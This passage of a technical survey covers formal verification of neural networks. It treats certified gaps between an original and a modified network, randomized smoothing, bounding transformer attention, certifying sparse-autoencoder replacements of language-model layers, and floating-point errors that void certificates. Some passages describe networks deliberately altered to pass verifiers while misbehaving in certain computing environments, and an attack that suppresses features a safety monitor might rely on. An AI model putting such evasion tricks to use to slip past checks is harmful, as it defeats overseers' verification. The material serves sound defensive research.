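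The symmetric and asymmetric properties can give different results, for example for a classifier with one input x and the logits x and 0. Its confidence reaches 75% about 1.1 from the decision boundary at x = 0, so inputs it assigns to different classes with at least that confidence are at least about 2.2 apart. If inputs may differ by up to 1.5, the symmetric property holds at τ = 0.75, but the asymmetric one fails because a confident input at 1.1 has a neighbour at −0.4 in the other class.

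Athavale and her co-authors tested four networks with input changes of 0.001, and two of them also with larger changes. The thresholds ranged from 0.6 to 0.99, and each question had a limit of two hours. The last column shows the results of the 2024 tool by Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, which were the same for both properties:

| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | Questions per property | Asymmetric: proved | Symmetric: proved | 2024 tool: proved |
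|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Particle jets | 80 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | | | 20 | 12 | 15 | 2 |

For the asymmetric property, TwoSafe ran out of time on six of the remaining questions and out of memory on two. For the symmetric property, it found one real counterexample and ran out of time on four. The 2024 tool's own tests covered networks with at most 15 ReLUs. Here it often raised false alarms on the jet network, because its approximation of softmax is too coarse for five classes.

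The step from 15 ReLUs to 500 is partly due to training the largest network with L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and tends to set many of them to zero. TwoSafe finished every successful proof on that network in under 13 seconds without splitting. On the smaller ACAS Xu network, which has six layers of 50 neurons, the symmetric proof at τ = 0.6 took almost two hours and 168,798 splits.

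The ACAS Xu proofs may also be vacuous, since the property holds automatically if no input in the region reaches the confidence threshold. TwoSafe found inputs that reach the tested thresholds on the other three networks but none on ACAS Xu, and there is good reason to suspect that none exist. If this network's scores stay within the usual ACAS Xu range of −0.5 to 0.5, no class can score more than 1 above another. With five classes, the confidence is then at most e/(e + 4), or about 40%, which is below the lowest tested threshold of 60%.

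A TwoSafe certificate can be combined with δ-Top-1 equivalence, though less freely than margins can. Suppose f satisfies the symmetric property at τ, and g chooses the same class as f wherever f's confidence is at least τ. Then, for any two nearby inputs where f is confident, both networks choose the same class at both inputs. If f is confident at x but not at a nearby input x', the asymmetric property still ensures that f chooses the same class at both. But the equivalence certificate doesn't cover x', so g may choose another class there.

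### Reusing the work behind a proof

A developer can also re-verify the modified network, reusing the old proof to save time. If verifiers prove that f and g both choose class A throughout a region, the two networks are Top-1 equivalent there, even without a bound on the difference between their scores.

In 2022, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic introduced FANC, a tool that saves parts of a proof as templates. A template is a set of hidden-layer values for which the rest of the network always gives the right answer. In f, for example, whenever x1 + x2 is at most 1 and the unstable ReLU outputs at most 0.4, the network's output is at most 1.4. These two conditions define a template that also works for g, because g has the same last layer. To prove that g stays below 1.5 on a small box, a verifier only has to show that the first layer's outputs fall inside the template.

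If later layers have changed, FANC first adjusts the template and checks it on the new network. It can then use one template for many input regions, such as all the positions where an attacker might place a patch on an image. FANC verified quantized and pruned networks up to 4.1 times as fast as verification from scratch.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues followed in 2023 with IVAN, which reuses the tree of cases from branch and bound. To prove that f stays below 2.2, the verifier splits once on the unstable neuron, which gives two cases. For g, it can start with those two cases instead of first trying to prove the claim without splitting. The cases cover the whole region whatever the weights are, and the verifier computes new bounds for each, so any proof it finds is valid even if an outdated tree makes the search slower.

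A tree with n final cases has n − 1 earlier ones, so skipping the earlier ones saves at most about half of the bound computations. To save more, IVAN removes splits that barely improved the bounds for the original network and uses their results to choose new ones. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as a fresh run on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu networks.

These speedups are small compared with the several-hundred-fold speedups that Teuber and colleagues measured for VeryDiff, but the tasks differ. FANC and IVAN prove a property of the new network without computing how far it is from the old one, so they can succeed even if the two networks' scores are far apart.

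### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing obtains robustness certificates by sampling. In the version that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, the user adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, runs the network on many noisy copies, and takes the most common class as the answer. This procedure is the smoothed classifier. Let p be the probability that the network chooses the top class on a noisy copy. If p is above 0.5, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

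R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64.

The certificate covers a continuous region even though the samples all come from noise around one input, because averaging over noise limits how quickly p can change as the input moves. This limit plays the same role as the Lipschitz constant in the grid method, but the user doesn't have to derive it from the weights. Smoothing therefore works for networks of any architecture, including those too large for the other verifiers or available only through queries.

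The guarantee is weaker in two ways. Nobody knows p exactly, so the user estimates a lower limit from the samples, and that limit holds only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. Banerjee and Singh cite the probabilistic guarantee and the computation needed to run a smoothed model as drawbacks of this approach.

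When a developer modifies the network, p changes and the old certificate no longer applies. Incremental smoothing, which Ugare and colleagues introduced in a later paper, avoids estimating the new p from scratch. It estimates the disagreement rate ζ, the probability that the old and new networks choose different classes on the same noisy input. The new network chooses the old top class with a probability of at least p − ζ, so its certified radius is at least

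σ·Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

Suppose 100,000 samples have shown that p, the probability of choosing the top class under noise, is at least 90% for the original network. The developer then runs both networks on the same 1,000 noisy inputs, and they disagree on 5. With 99.9% confidence, the probability ζ that they disagree is at most 1.64%. The new network therefore chooses the top class with probability at least 88.4%, which gives a radius of 0.60, compared with 0.64 for the original. If the developer ignored the old certificate and used only the new network's results on the 1,000 inputs, and it chose the top class on 903 of them, the lower limit would be 87% and the radius 0.56.

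Reuse helps here because the networks rarely disagree, and for a given number of samples, the confidence limits on a rate near 0.5% are much narrower than on one near 90%. The advantage disappears as the networks become less similar. With 15 disagreements instead of 5, the developer would get about the same radius by starting over. The combined certificate also depends on two estimates, so if each holds with 99.9% confidence, both hold with at least 99.8%.

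The smoothing theorem also applies to the disagreement rate itself. If the rate is at most ζ at one input, then at any input within a distance r it is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ζ) + r/σ).

With ζ = 1.64% and σ = 0.5, the two networks disagree on at most 5.1% of noisy copies of any input within 0.25 of the original input. Samples from a single point therefore bound their disagreement over a continuous region. However, the bound applies to an average over noise, so the networks may still choose different classes at any particular input in that region.

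## Certifying differences inside language models

Most of the verifiers described above are designed for networks that multiply uncertain numbers by fixed weights and then apply a ReLU. A transformer also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, which makes its outputs much harder to bound. The strictest comparisons inside language models so far cover one layer at a time.

### Products of uncertain numbers

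An attention head scores each pair of tokens (words or pieces of words) by the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. Both can vary with the input, so bounding the score means bounding products of two variables. Splitting the region can make a linear bound exact for a ReLU, but not for such a product, because its graph is a saddle with no flat pieces.

The product x1·x2 on the unit square is a simple example. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, enclose each product between two planes above and two below. Here the planes are

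x1·x2 ≤ x1, x1·x2 ≤ x2, x1·x2 ≥ 0 and x1·x2 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1.

At the centre of the square the product is 0.25, but the planes allow anything from 0 to 0.5.

A verifier that carries linear bounds backwards can bound a product with only one plane above and one below. An older method by Shi and colleagues always picks the same plane on each side, while BuFFeT, a tool by Liu, Zhang and Zhao, blends two candidates. The smaller of two upper planes U1 and U2 equals U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2). Replacing this ReLU with a lower line of slope α gives the upper plane (1 − α)·U1 + α·U2. BuFFeT can then choose α for each product the way other verifiers choose slopes for ordinary ReLUs. In tests on ten sentiment classifiers, it gave tighter results than the fixed plane on most questions.

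Zonotopes keep the linear part of a product and replace the rest with a new symbol. With x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2,

x1·x2 = 0.25 + 0.25·e1 + 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e1·e2.

Replacing e1·e2 with e3 gives the range [−0.5, 1], while the true range is [0, 1]. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepT, a verifier that extended zonotopes to dot products and softmax. DeepT can also limit several symbols jointly, which suits inputs that move within a ball instead of a box. On average, it certified radii 28 times as large as those certified by the best earlier method.

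For a pair of networks, separate relaxations cause the same trouble as before. Suppose one network computes x1·x2 and the other 0.9·x1·x2. Even with the best blend of planes for each, the bound on the difference is [−0.45, 0.50], while the true range is [0, 0.10]. But products also have an exact difference rule:

q1·k1 − q2·k2 = (q1 − q2)·k1 + q2·(k1 − k2).

In the example, the x2 factors are equal and the other factors differ by 0.1·x1, so the rule gives the exact range [0, 0.10]. Layer-by-layer tracking could therefore work for attention too, if the two models have matching heads.

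The number of products is itself a problem. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, and each score is a sum of 64 products. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore requires about 4.6 billion products, each with its own error.

### Softmax and normalization

After computing the scores, the head applies softmax to them and averages the tokens' values using the resulting attention weights. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) call softmax attention "the reason" that transformers are harder to verify than other networks, but they also show that a verifier can bound the softmax step exactly if the values are fixed and each score has a known range.

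Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 4, and each attention score can be anywhere between 0 and 1. To maximise the weighted average of the values, the verifier sorts the tokens by value, then gives the top few a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. There are only four ways to do this, and the maximum, 2.52, comes from giving only the third token a score of 1. Bounding each attention weight separately would give a looser bound of 2.88, because it would allow the second and third tokens a weight of 57.6% each, which adds up to more than 100%.

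On small image classifiers with attention, this exact step raised the share of certified images from 20% to 78% in a test on telling handwritten zeros from ones, where pixels could change by up to 3% of the brightness range. With all ten digits and changes of up to 2%, the share rose only from 3% to 13%.

The remaining looseness arises because the score ranges omit the relationship between a token's score and its value. Both depend on the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. A change to the embedding that raises the score may lower the value, but the verifier combines the highest score with the highest value.

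*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the dot products are the harder part. Finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, if the query and a key can both vary within boxes, but it takes only polynomial time if the query is fixed. The paper also proves that the total change in the attention weights is at most half the spread of the score changes, which is the largest change minus the smallest. This bound holds for any two lists of scores, so it also limits how much the same head's attention weights can differ between two models.

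Ataei's method bounds a whole attention head at once with a semidefinite program that links the attention scores to the values. In tests on every head of GPT-2, the context had five tokens, and all their vectors could move. When each could move by 0.1% of its length, the new bound typically exceeded the largest output found by 0.9% of the output's range, while CROWN's bound exceeded it by 8.3%. When each could move by 1%, these gaps were 9.8% and 217%. But the new method took about 22 seconds per head, while CROWN took about 0.02 seconds.

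Normalization adds another kind of error. Before each attention layer and each MLP (the feed-forward part of a transformer block), GPT-2 subtracts the mean from a token's 768 numbers and divides them by their standard deviation, which depends on a sum of 768 squares. If the numbers together can move at most a Euclidean distance r, the squares of their changes sum to at most r². A verifier that bounds each square separately allows every number to move almost the full distance at once. Ataei calculates that this overestimates the squared term by a factor of 767.

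Such errors build up within a block. Ataei subtracted the linear approximation from GPT-2 blocks and used CROWN to bound the nonlinear remainder. The bounds were on the order of 100 times too large.

### From words to regions

Text inputs are discrete and don't form continuous regions. If only one token of a prompt can change, GPT-2's vocabulary allows 50,257 inputs, and running both models on all of them gives the exact maximum difference. If ten tokens can change, there are about 10^47 inputs, which is too many to test.

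Verifiers instead enclose the allowed tokens' embeddings in a continuous set, such as a ball, a box or the convex hull of a word's synonyms. A sentence with 20 words and five choices for each has about 10^14 versions, but 20 such sets, one per word, cover them all. Bonaert and his co-authors used this method to certify classifiers against every combination of synonyms in long texts, where checking each combination separately would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

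The region also contains points between the embeddings that correspond to no word. A disagreement at one of these points prevents a proof even if the models agree on all real text. Regions of this kind also cover only substitutions, as *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out. Inserting or deleting a word moves every later token to a different position, so the new sentence is usually outside the region.

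If retraining has changed the embeddings, the same word becomes a different list of numbers in each model, which makes the two models harder to compare. A verifier can still connect the two inputs by using the same mixing weights in both hulls. For example, if the first model receives the point 30% of the way from its embedding of "big" to its embedding of "large", the second receives the point 30% of the way between its own embeddings of those words.

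### The largest models

For complete transformers, strict proofs over a continuous region still cover only small models, such as the vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026. The largest model in BuFFeT's tests was TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify that the next token predicted by the full GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) stays the same when the input embeddings change slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. But its bound includes a safety multiplier, now set to 2.0. A multiplier of 1.5 would have certified 54%, but it produced some false certificates.

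A search then found no false certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is useful evidence but not a proof. The checks cover only 150 different samples, so by the 3/n rule the true error rate could still be about 2%. It could be higher if the same samples guided the choice of the multiplier, or if the search missed counterexamples.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply sound verification to larger language models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, but only one layer at a time. They compare each layer with a second network that is supposed to do the same thing, so their certificates bound the difference between the two.

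### A layer and its replacement

GPT-2 represents each token as 768 numbers, called the residual stream. Each of its 12 blocks adds the output of an attention layer to this stream, then the output of an MLP. The MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things.

Interpretability researchers therefore train replacements with many more neurons, of which only a few are active at a time. These neurons, called features, often have a recognisable meaning. A transcoder imitates the MLP, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the residual stream. For GPT-2, both have 24,576 features. Researchers then use the active features to explain what the model is doing, but the explanation is valid only if the replacement behaves like the original.

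Ladner and Althoff measure this with the difference network, which computes MLP(x) − TC(x) for a transcoder and x − SAE(x) for an SAE. They look for the smallest δ for which they can prove that no coordinate of the network's output exceeds δ in absolute value for any input in a region.

Their verifier uses zonotopes. It encloses the MLP's output in M1·x + E1 and the transcoder's in M2·x + E2, where M1 and M2 are matrices and E1 and E2 contain the relaxation errors. The difference is then in

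(M1 − M2)·x + E1 − E2.

The linear parts can cancel, but the relaxation errors can't, which is the weakness of difference networks described earlier. Differential verification can't avoid this problem here, because the transcoder's 24,576 hidden neurons don't correspond to the MLP's 3,072. The comparison is simpler for an SAE, because its output is compared with x itself, which has no relaxation error.

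The verifier calculates the slope for each feature from intervals, then multiplies the transcoder's two weight matrices and these slopes into a single 768 × 768 matrix. This saves memory because the verifier never builds a zonotope with 24,576 dimensions.

To build the regions, Ladner and Althoff took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and in each chose a word with many meanings. They replaced earlier words with synonyms, ran every version through the model, and recorded the residual stream at the chosen word. The region is the smallest box that contains all the recorded values.

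For each box, the search starts with δ = 100, halving δ after each proof and doubling it after each failure. Once there has been both a proof and a failure, it tries values in between, with at most 12 attempts in total. A separate attack looks for the largest real gap in the box, so the exact value lies between the attack's result and the proved bound. On a laptop, this typically took 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer.

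### Results by layer

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical certified bound for the SAE is below 1, which is about as much as rephrasing the sentence can change the residual stream. The certified gap grows in later layers, where Ladner and Althoff consider it too large for meaningful interpretation. Looseness in the bounds alone doesn't explain the growth, because the gaps found by attacks grow too. The gap is usually larger for transcoders than for SAEs, because imitating an MLP is harder than reproducing an input.

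The same pattern appears in the SAEs of four larger models. Certification becomes harder when the SAE has an activation function less convenient than the ReLU. In Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 strongest for each input. The verifier has to allow for every feature that might be among them. These are the median results at layer 1:

| Change to the sentence | Features that may or may not be active | Largest gap found by attack | Certified bound |
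|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All earlier content words replaced | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Whole sentence rephrased | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

As the region grows, the bound becomes looser, from about 4 times the attack's result to about 10 times.

### Training for a smaller gap

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's SAE at layer 6, adding the size of the verifier's output set to the training loss. This lowered the median certified bound by roughly 90%, to about 50. The retrained SAE also uses 14 features per input on average, down from 74.

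A bound of 50 is still large, since the boxes at this layer typically extend only 0.69 from their centre in their widest direction. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound is above 800. However, this is the bound for the worst of 768 coordinates, and the bounds for the others may be much smaller.

The improvement also depends on the region. Ladner and Althoff repeated the test with boxes that have the same radius in every coordinate, and got these median bounds:

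| Radius | Original SAE | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Here retraining lowers the bound by 40% to 70% at the three larger radii but nearly triples it at the smallest. In a tiny box, the bound mostly reflects how well the SAE reconstructs the original sentence, so retraining seems to have made the SAE worse at reconstruction. Ladner and Althoff describe this loss as slight. The figures in the last row are rough because they are steps of the search (51,200 is 100 doubled nine times).

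A small gap doesn't guarantee a stable interpretation. Ladner and Althoff also calculated how many of the SAE's 20 strongest features must stay among the top 20 throughout the box. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 met this condition.

They attribute this to GPT-2, whose predicted next token changes for 21% of the sentences when one word is replaced with a synonym. That is plausible, but the test is also strict. It compares each feature's lowest value with the highest values of all the others, even though there may be no single input that produces all these values. More than three features may therefore survive in practice.

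### What the certificates cover

A certificate from this work has the form "if the activations at this layer are in this box, the gap is at most δ". The box contains the activations for every paraphrase the researchers tried. The activations for other paraphrases may fall outside the box, and then the certificate doesn't apply. This weakens any claim about text, but not the claim about the layer.

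The box also contains activations that no sentence produces, and an attack may find its largest gap at one of them. In one example, a request to "culture a sample" activates four biology-related features in Gemma 2 2B, and an attack removes all four. The researchers built the box from harmless substitutions, such as "somebody" for "someone", and then searched inside it. The point they found may not match the activation of any real sentence, so the example doesn't prove that a synonym alone would fool a safety monitor.

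To cover all the text in an embedding region, each layer's box must contain everything the previous layers can produce from that region. Ladner and Althoff propose checking this block by block. The first box contains the embeddings, and for each block, the verifier tries to prove that every input in its box leads to an output inside the next box. If the proof succeeds for all 12 blocks, the activations for any text in the region stay inside the boxes, so all the per-layer certificates apply to that text.

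The chain is still incomplete because the boxes at layer 6 of GPT-2 are about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff suggest enlarging them, using more computing time to get tighter bounds, or retraining the language model. Enlarging the boxes raises the bound sharply. In the last table, increasing the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the original SAE's bound from 11 to 68, and increasing it from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the bound from 320 to 51,200.

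### From layers to two whole models

With a closed chain, per-layer bounds could be combined into a bound between two complete language models. The second model might be a quantized copy, or GPT-2 with every MLP replaced by its transcoder. Let D_k be the largest difference between the two residual streams after block k. By the triangle inequality,

D_k ≤ L_k·D_(k−1) + δ_k,

where δ_k is the certified gap between the two versions of block k at the same input, and L_k is the most that the original block can magnify a difference.

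After the first block, the two models' activations differ, so the certificate for δ_k must hold on a box that contains both. This box is the original model's box widened by D_(k−1). Widening the box makes δ_k larger, which widens the next box further.

Suppose each of 12 blocks adds a gap of 0.01. The final bound is 0.12 if no block magnifies differences, 2.6 if each can magnify them by 1.5, and 41 if each can double them. Magnification below 1 is unlikely, because each block's output is its input plus an added term. With gaps as large as those certified for GPT-2's SAE at layer 6, the final bound would be useless at any of these rates. The bound could be tighter for two models with matching weights, since a tool could track their differences through each block instead of multiplying by L_k.

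### Over generated text

A language model generates one token at a time and adds each token to its input. If two models always choose the most likely token, they generate the same text as long as the first model's margin, the gap between its two largest logits, exceeds 2ε at every step, where ε bounds the difference between the two models' logits. After the first token that differs, the models have different inputs, so a bound for equal inputs no longer applies.

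If the models sample their tokens, small differences add up. Each token's log-probability can differ by up to 2ε, so the log-probability of a text of T tokens can differ by up to 2εT. With ε = 0.1 and 100 tokens, one model could be e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely as the other to write a particular text.

The chance of a kind of outcome, such as any harmful answer, differs much less. The KL divergence per token is at most ε²/2, and these amounts add up over the text. By Pinsker's inequality, which converts KL divergence into a difference in probability, the chance of any outcome differs by at most

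ε·√T/2.

For ε = 0.1 this is 5 percentage points for one token and 50 for 100 tokens. To stay within 5 points over 100 tokens, ε must be at most 0.01.

Both results require the bound to hold for every text that the first model could have written so far. A bound over a region around one prompt isn't enough, because each new token multiplies the number of possible texts by up to 50,257.

### Accuracy proofs for tiny transformers

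Another approach is to prove how often a model is right. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for transformers with one attention layer and no MLP, trained to output the largest of K numbers.

The simplest way to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. If the input is four numbers between 1 and 64, that takes 16.8 million runs. Understanding how the model works can shorten the proof. Ignoring positions, each attention score depends on only two tokens, so 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores cover every input. If larger numbers reliably get higher scores, a program can use this to prove a bound without trying every combination.

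The length of the proof and the tightness of its bound also test the explanation. A wrong explanation leaves more of the model's behaviour unexplained, and the proof has to assume the worst case for that part. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways to judge explanations of neural networks, cites later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that uses the same method.

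Such proofs can also compare two models. If one is right on at least 95% of inputs and the other on at least 97%, they give the same answer on at least 92%, however different their weights are. This bounds how often they disagree but not how far apart their scores are, and it works only for tasks with a single correct answer.

Gross and colleagues found that small errors without recognisable structure were a key obstacle. A worst-case proof has to cover the case where all these errors act in the same harmful direction, so they compound from one step to the next. The error symbols of a difference network cause the same problem. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones, which would give up the strict guarantee.

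### Estimates without a guarantee

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has worked on estimating the probability of outputs that are too rare to appear in a random sample. One way to estimate such probabilities without sampling is to carry a simple description of the input distribution, such as its mean and variance, through the network and assume that whatever the description leaves out behaves like ordinary noise.

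For f and g, suppose x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The input to f's unstable ReLU, x1 − x2, then has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.408. If we treat it as normally distributed, the ReLU's average output is 0.1629. The same calculation gives 0.1312 for g. We can thus estimate the average gap as about 0.0316 without running either network. The true average gap is 0.0317.

The same shortcut is much less accurate for rare events. The normal distribution gives x1 − x2 a 0.7% chance of exceeding 1, which is impossible on the unit square. It gives a 1.0% chance of exceeding 0.95, but the true probability is 0.125%. In a large network, the true probability may not be available for comparison. Interval arithmetic gave a much looser bound on the average gap, but it immediately rules out any value above 1.

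## What can void a certificate or put it out of reach

A certified difference bound is a theorem about two mathematical functions, but the deployed programs may compute slightly different ones. The verifier that produced the bound may have a bug, and someone may have altered one of the networks so that no practical test reveals where it differs from the original.

### Two functions from one set of weights

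Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that differential verification treats all numbers as exact, as do α,β-CROWN and most other verifiers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits, so it rounds the weight 0.9 in g to about 0.899999976. The gap between f and g at (1, 0) is then 0.100000024, slightly more than the exact bound of 0.1.

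Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 from left to right correctly gives 2. If the computer starts with 16,777,216 (2^24) and adds the 1s one at a time, the result is 0, because the next number it can represent is 16,777,218 and each sum rounds back down to 16,777,216.

Graphics cards add many terms in parallel, in an order that can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, so two copies of a network with the same weights may give different outputs. The layer-by-layer method still certifies a difference of exactly 0 between them.

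Rounding can break the rules that verifiers rely on. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases and its slope never exceeds 1, so the differential rule for ReLUs should hold for it too. But Manino, Farias and colleagues show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) that its 32-bit version falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003. The ReLU doesn't have this problem because it only compares a number with 0.

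### How rounding produces false certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete MILP verifier, on two small image classifiers. For 32 images per classifier, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then looked for a nearby image that an actual program would misclassify. Across five standard ways of running each network, they found such an image in 82 of 320 cases, refuting the verifier's claim. The fastest but least precise method of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

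CROWN produced no false certificates for the digit images in this test, because its looser bounds couldn't prove any of them robust. Loose bounds don't reliably prevent false certificates, though, since Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN produced one.

Many verifiers account for rounding, but only in their own calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact function, and practically sound if they hold for every output that the deployed program can produce.

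To test the difference, Szász and his co-authors altered a digit classifier to work normally in some computing environments and misclassify nearly everything in others. One version, running on a GPU with the PyTorch library, got 0.11% of test images right when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time. They tested ten verifier configurations on four altered versions, one that reacts to the precision of the numbers and three that react to the order of addition. All ten configurations caught the easiest of the three, but all ten wrongly certified images for the hardest of the three and for the version that reacts to precision. The hardest version never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should reject it anyway, because it is very hard to work out every order of addition that a complex system might use.

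These failures required specially designed weights. Murray looked for similar failures in three ordinary image classifiers, using a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions. At the usual perturbation sizes, the search refuted none of the certificates for test images. Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants that almost cancel out in exact arithmetic. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

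The same trick can invalidate a difference bound. Suppose a copy of f adds 16,777,216 to its output and then subtracts the same number. In exact arithmetic the copy equals f, so the difference is 0. In 32-bit arithmetic the copy can only output 0 or 2, so at (0.5, 0.5), where f gives 1, the copy gives 0.

### Adding a margin for rounding

A verifier can use outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, to guarantee that the computed range contains the exact value. This doesn't guarantee that the range contains the deployed program's output. In the sum of four numbers above, adding from left to right needs no rounding, so outward rounding gives the range [2, 2], but a program that adds in a different order still outputs 0.

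Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds with outward rounding cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision and the same fixed order of operations. If the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the one that gives the most extreme result, a problem they suspect is NP-hard.

Murray avoids that search with a standard error bound that holds for every order. If a program adds up n products, its error is at most

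((1 + u)^n − 1) · (the sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is 2^(−24) for 32-bit numbers. (A tiny extra term covers numbers very close to 0, and a separate check rules out numbers too large for the format.) For the four-number sum, this allows an error of about 8, which covers both answers. Murray carries these errors through the layers to get a limit E on how far rounding can move the output anywhere in the region.

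Murray uses E for robustness, but the triangle inequality extends it to pairs. If B is a sound bound on the difference in exact arithmetic, then

gap between the deployed networks ≤ B + E_f + E_g.

For f and g with 32-bit numbers, each margin E is below one millionth, so the deployed networks differ by less than 0.100003. With 16-bit numbers, the two margins total about 0.014, which raises the bound to about 0.114. The margins don't shrink as the networks become more alike, because each network rounds separately. If the weight in g were 0.999, the true difference would be about 0.001, and the 16-bit margins together would be about 14 times that difference.

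Murray measured what the margin costs in certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust. The last column uses a tighter margin, which the certifier obtains by also running the network with 64-bit numbers:

| Classifier | Exact arithmetic assumed | With 32-bit margin | With tighter margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
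| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and a typical CIFAR-10 input is about 200 times as large as the perturbation the certificate covers. At 16 bits, the method certified nothing on any classifier. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds up 3,072 products, and at that precision the error bound for such a sum is larger than the sum itself.

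The margin also holds only if the deployed program uses standard floating-point arithmetic. It does not cover accelerators that combine or approximate operations in nonstandard ways.

Another option is to remove the ambiguity from the deployed program. Jia and Rinard suggest quantizing the network until the program and the verifier agree exactly, since integer sums give the same result in any order as long as no number gets too large. Developers can also fix the order of operations with special libraries, but this slows the network. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking whether a remote computer ran the right model, instead accepts small deviations, using proven rounding limits together with unproven thresholds based on measured errors.

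In principle, a general software verifier could check the deployed code directly, including every rounding step. Manino and his co-authors tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest being a network with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the pieces and a wrong answer for 3%, so about one in five of their answers was wrong.

### Bugs in verifiers

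Even a sound method can give false results if its implementation has a bug. VNN-COMP finds such bugs mainly when two tools disagree, so a bug can go unnoticed when only one tool can answer a question. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2023 in which Marabou reported proofs for every question about a set of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists 403 incorrect results for Marabou. That count includes results that merely lacked a counterexample file, so the number of false proofs may be much lower.

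Zhou and her colleagues trained the SoundnessBench networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then discarded any of these planted counterexamples that a stronger attack could find. The remaining 206, across 26 networks, exposed bugs in the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The original benchmark mixes these questions with ordinary ones so that developers can't assume the answer. But in the competition version, Kaulen and colleagues state, every question has a counterexample. So a tool that never claims a proof on this benchmark passes the soundness test, even if its proofs elsewhere are wrong.

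The same idea would work for pairs of networks. A tester could build a pair with a known gap and reject any tool that certifies a smaller bound. Even f and g would catch someone using DiffPoly's affine rule on two different networks.

ACT, one of the VNN-COMP entrants, has a more sensitive check. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares each neuron's value with the bounds it has computed. If a value falls outside its bounds, the tool has a bug, even if the final answer is right. A tool that compares two networks could check the difference at each pair of neurons in the same way. Passing the check doesn't prove that the bounds are right.

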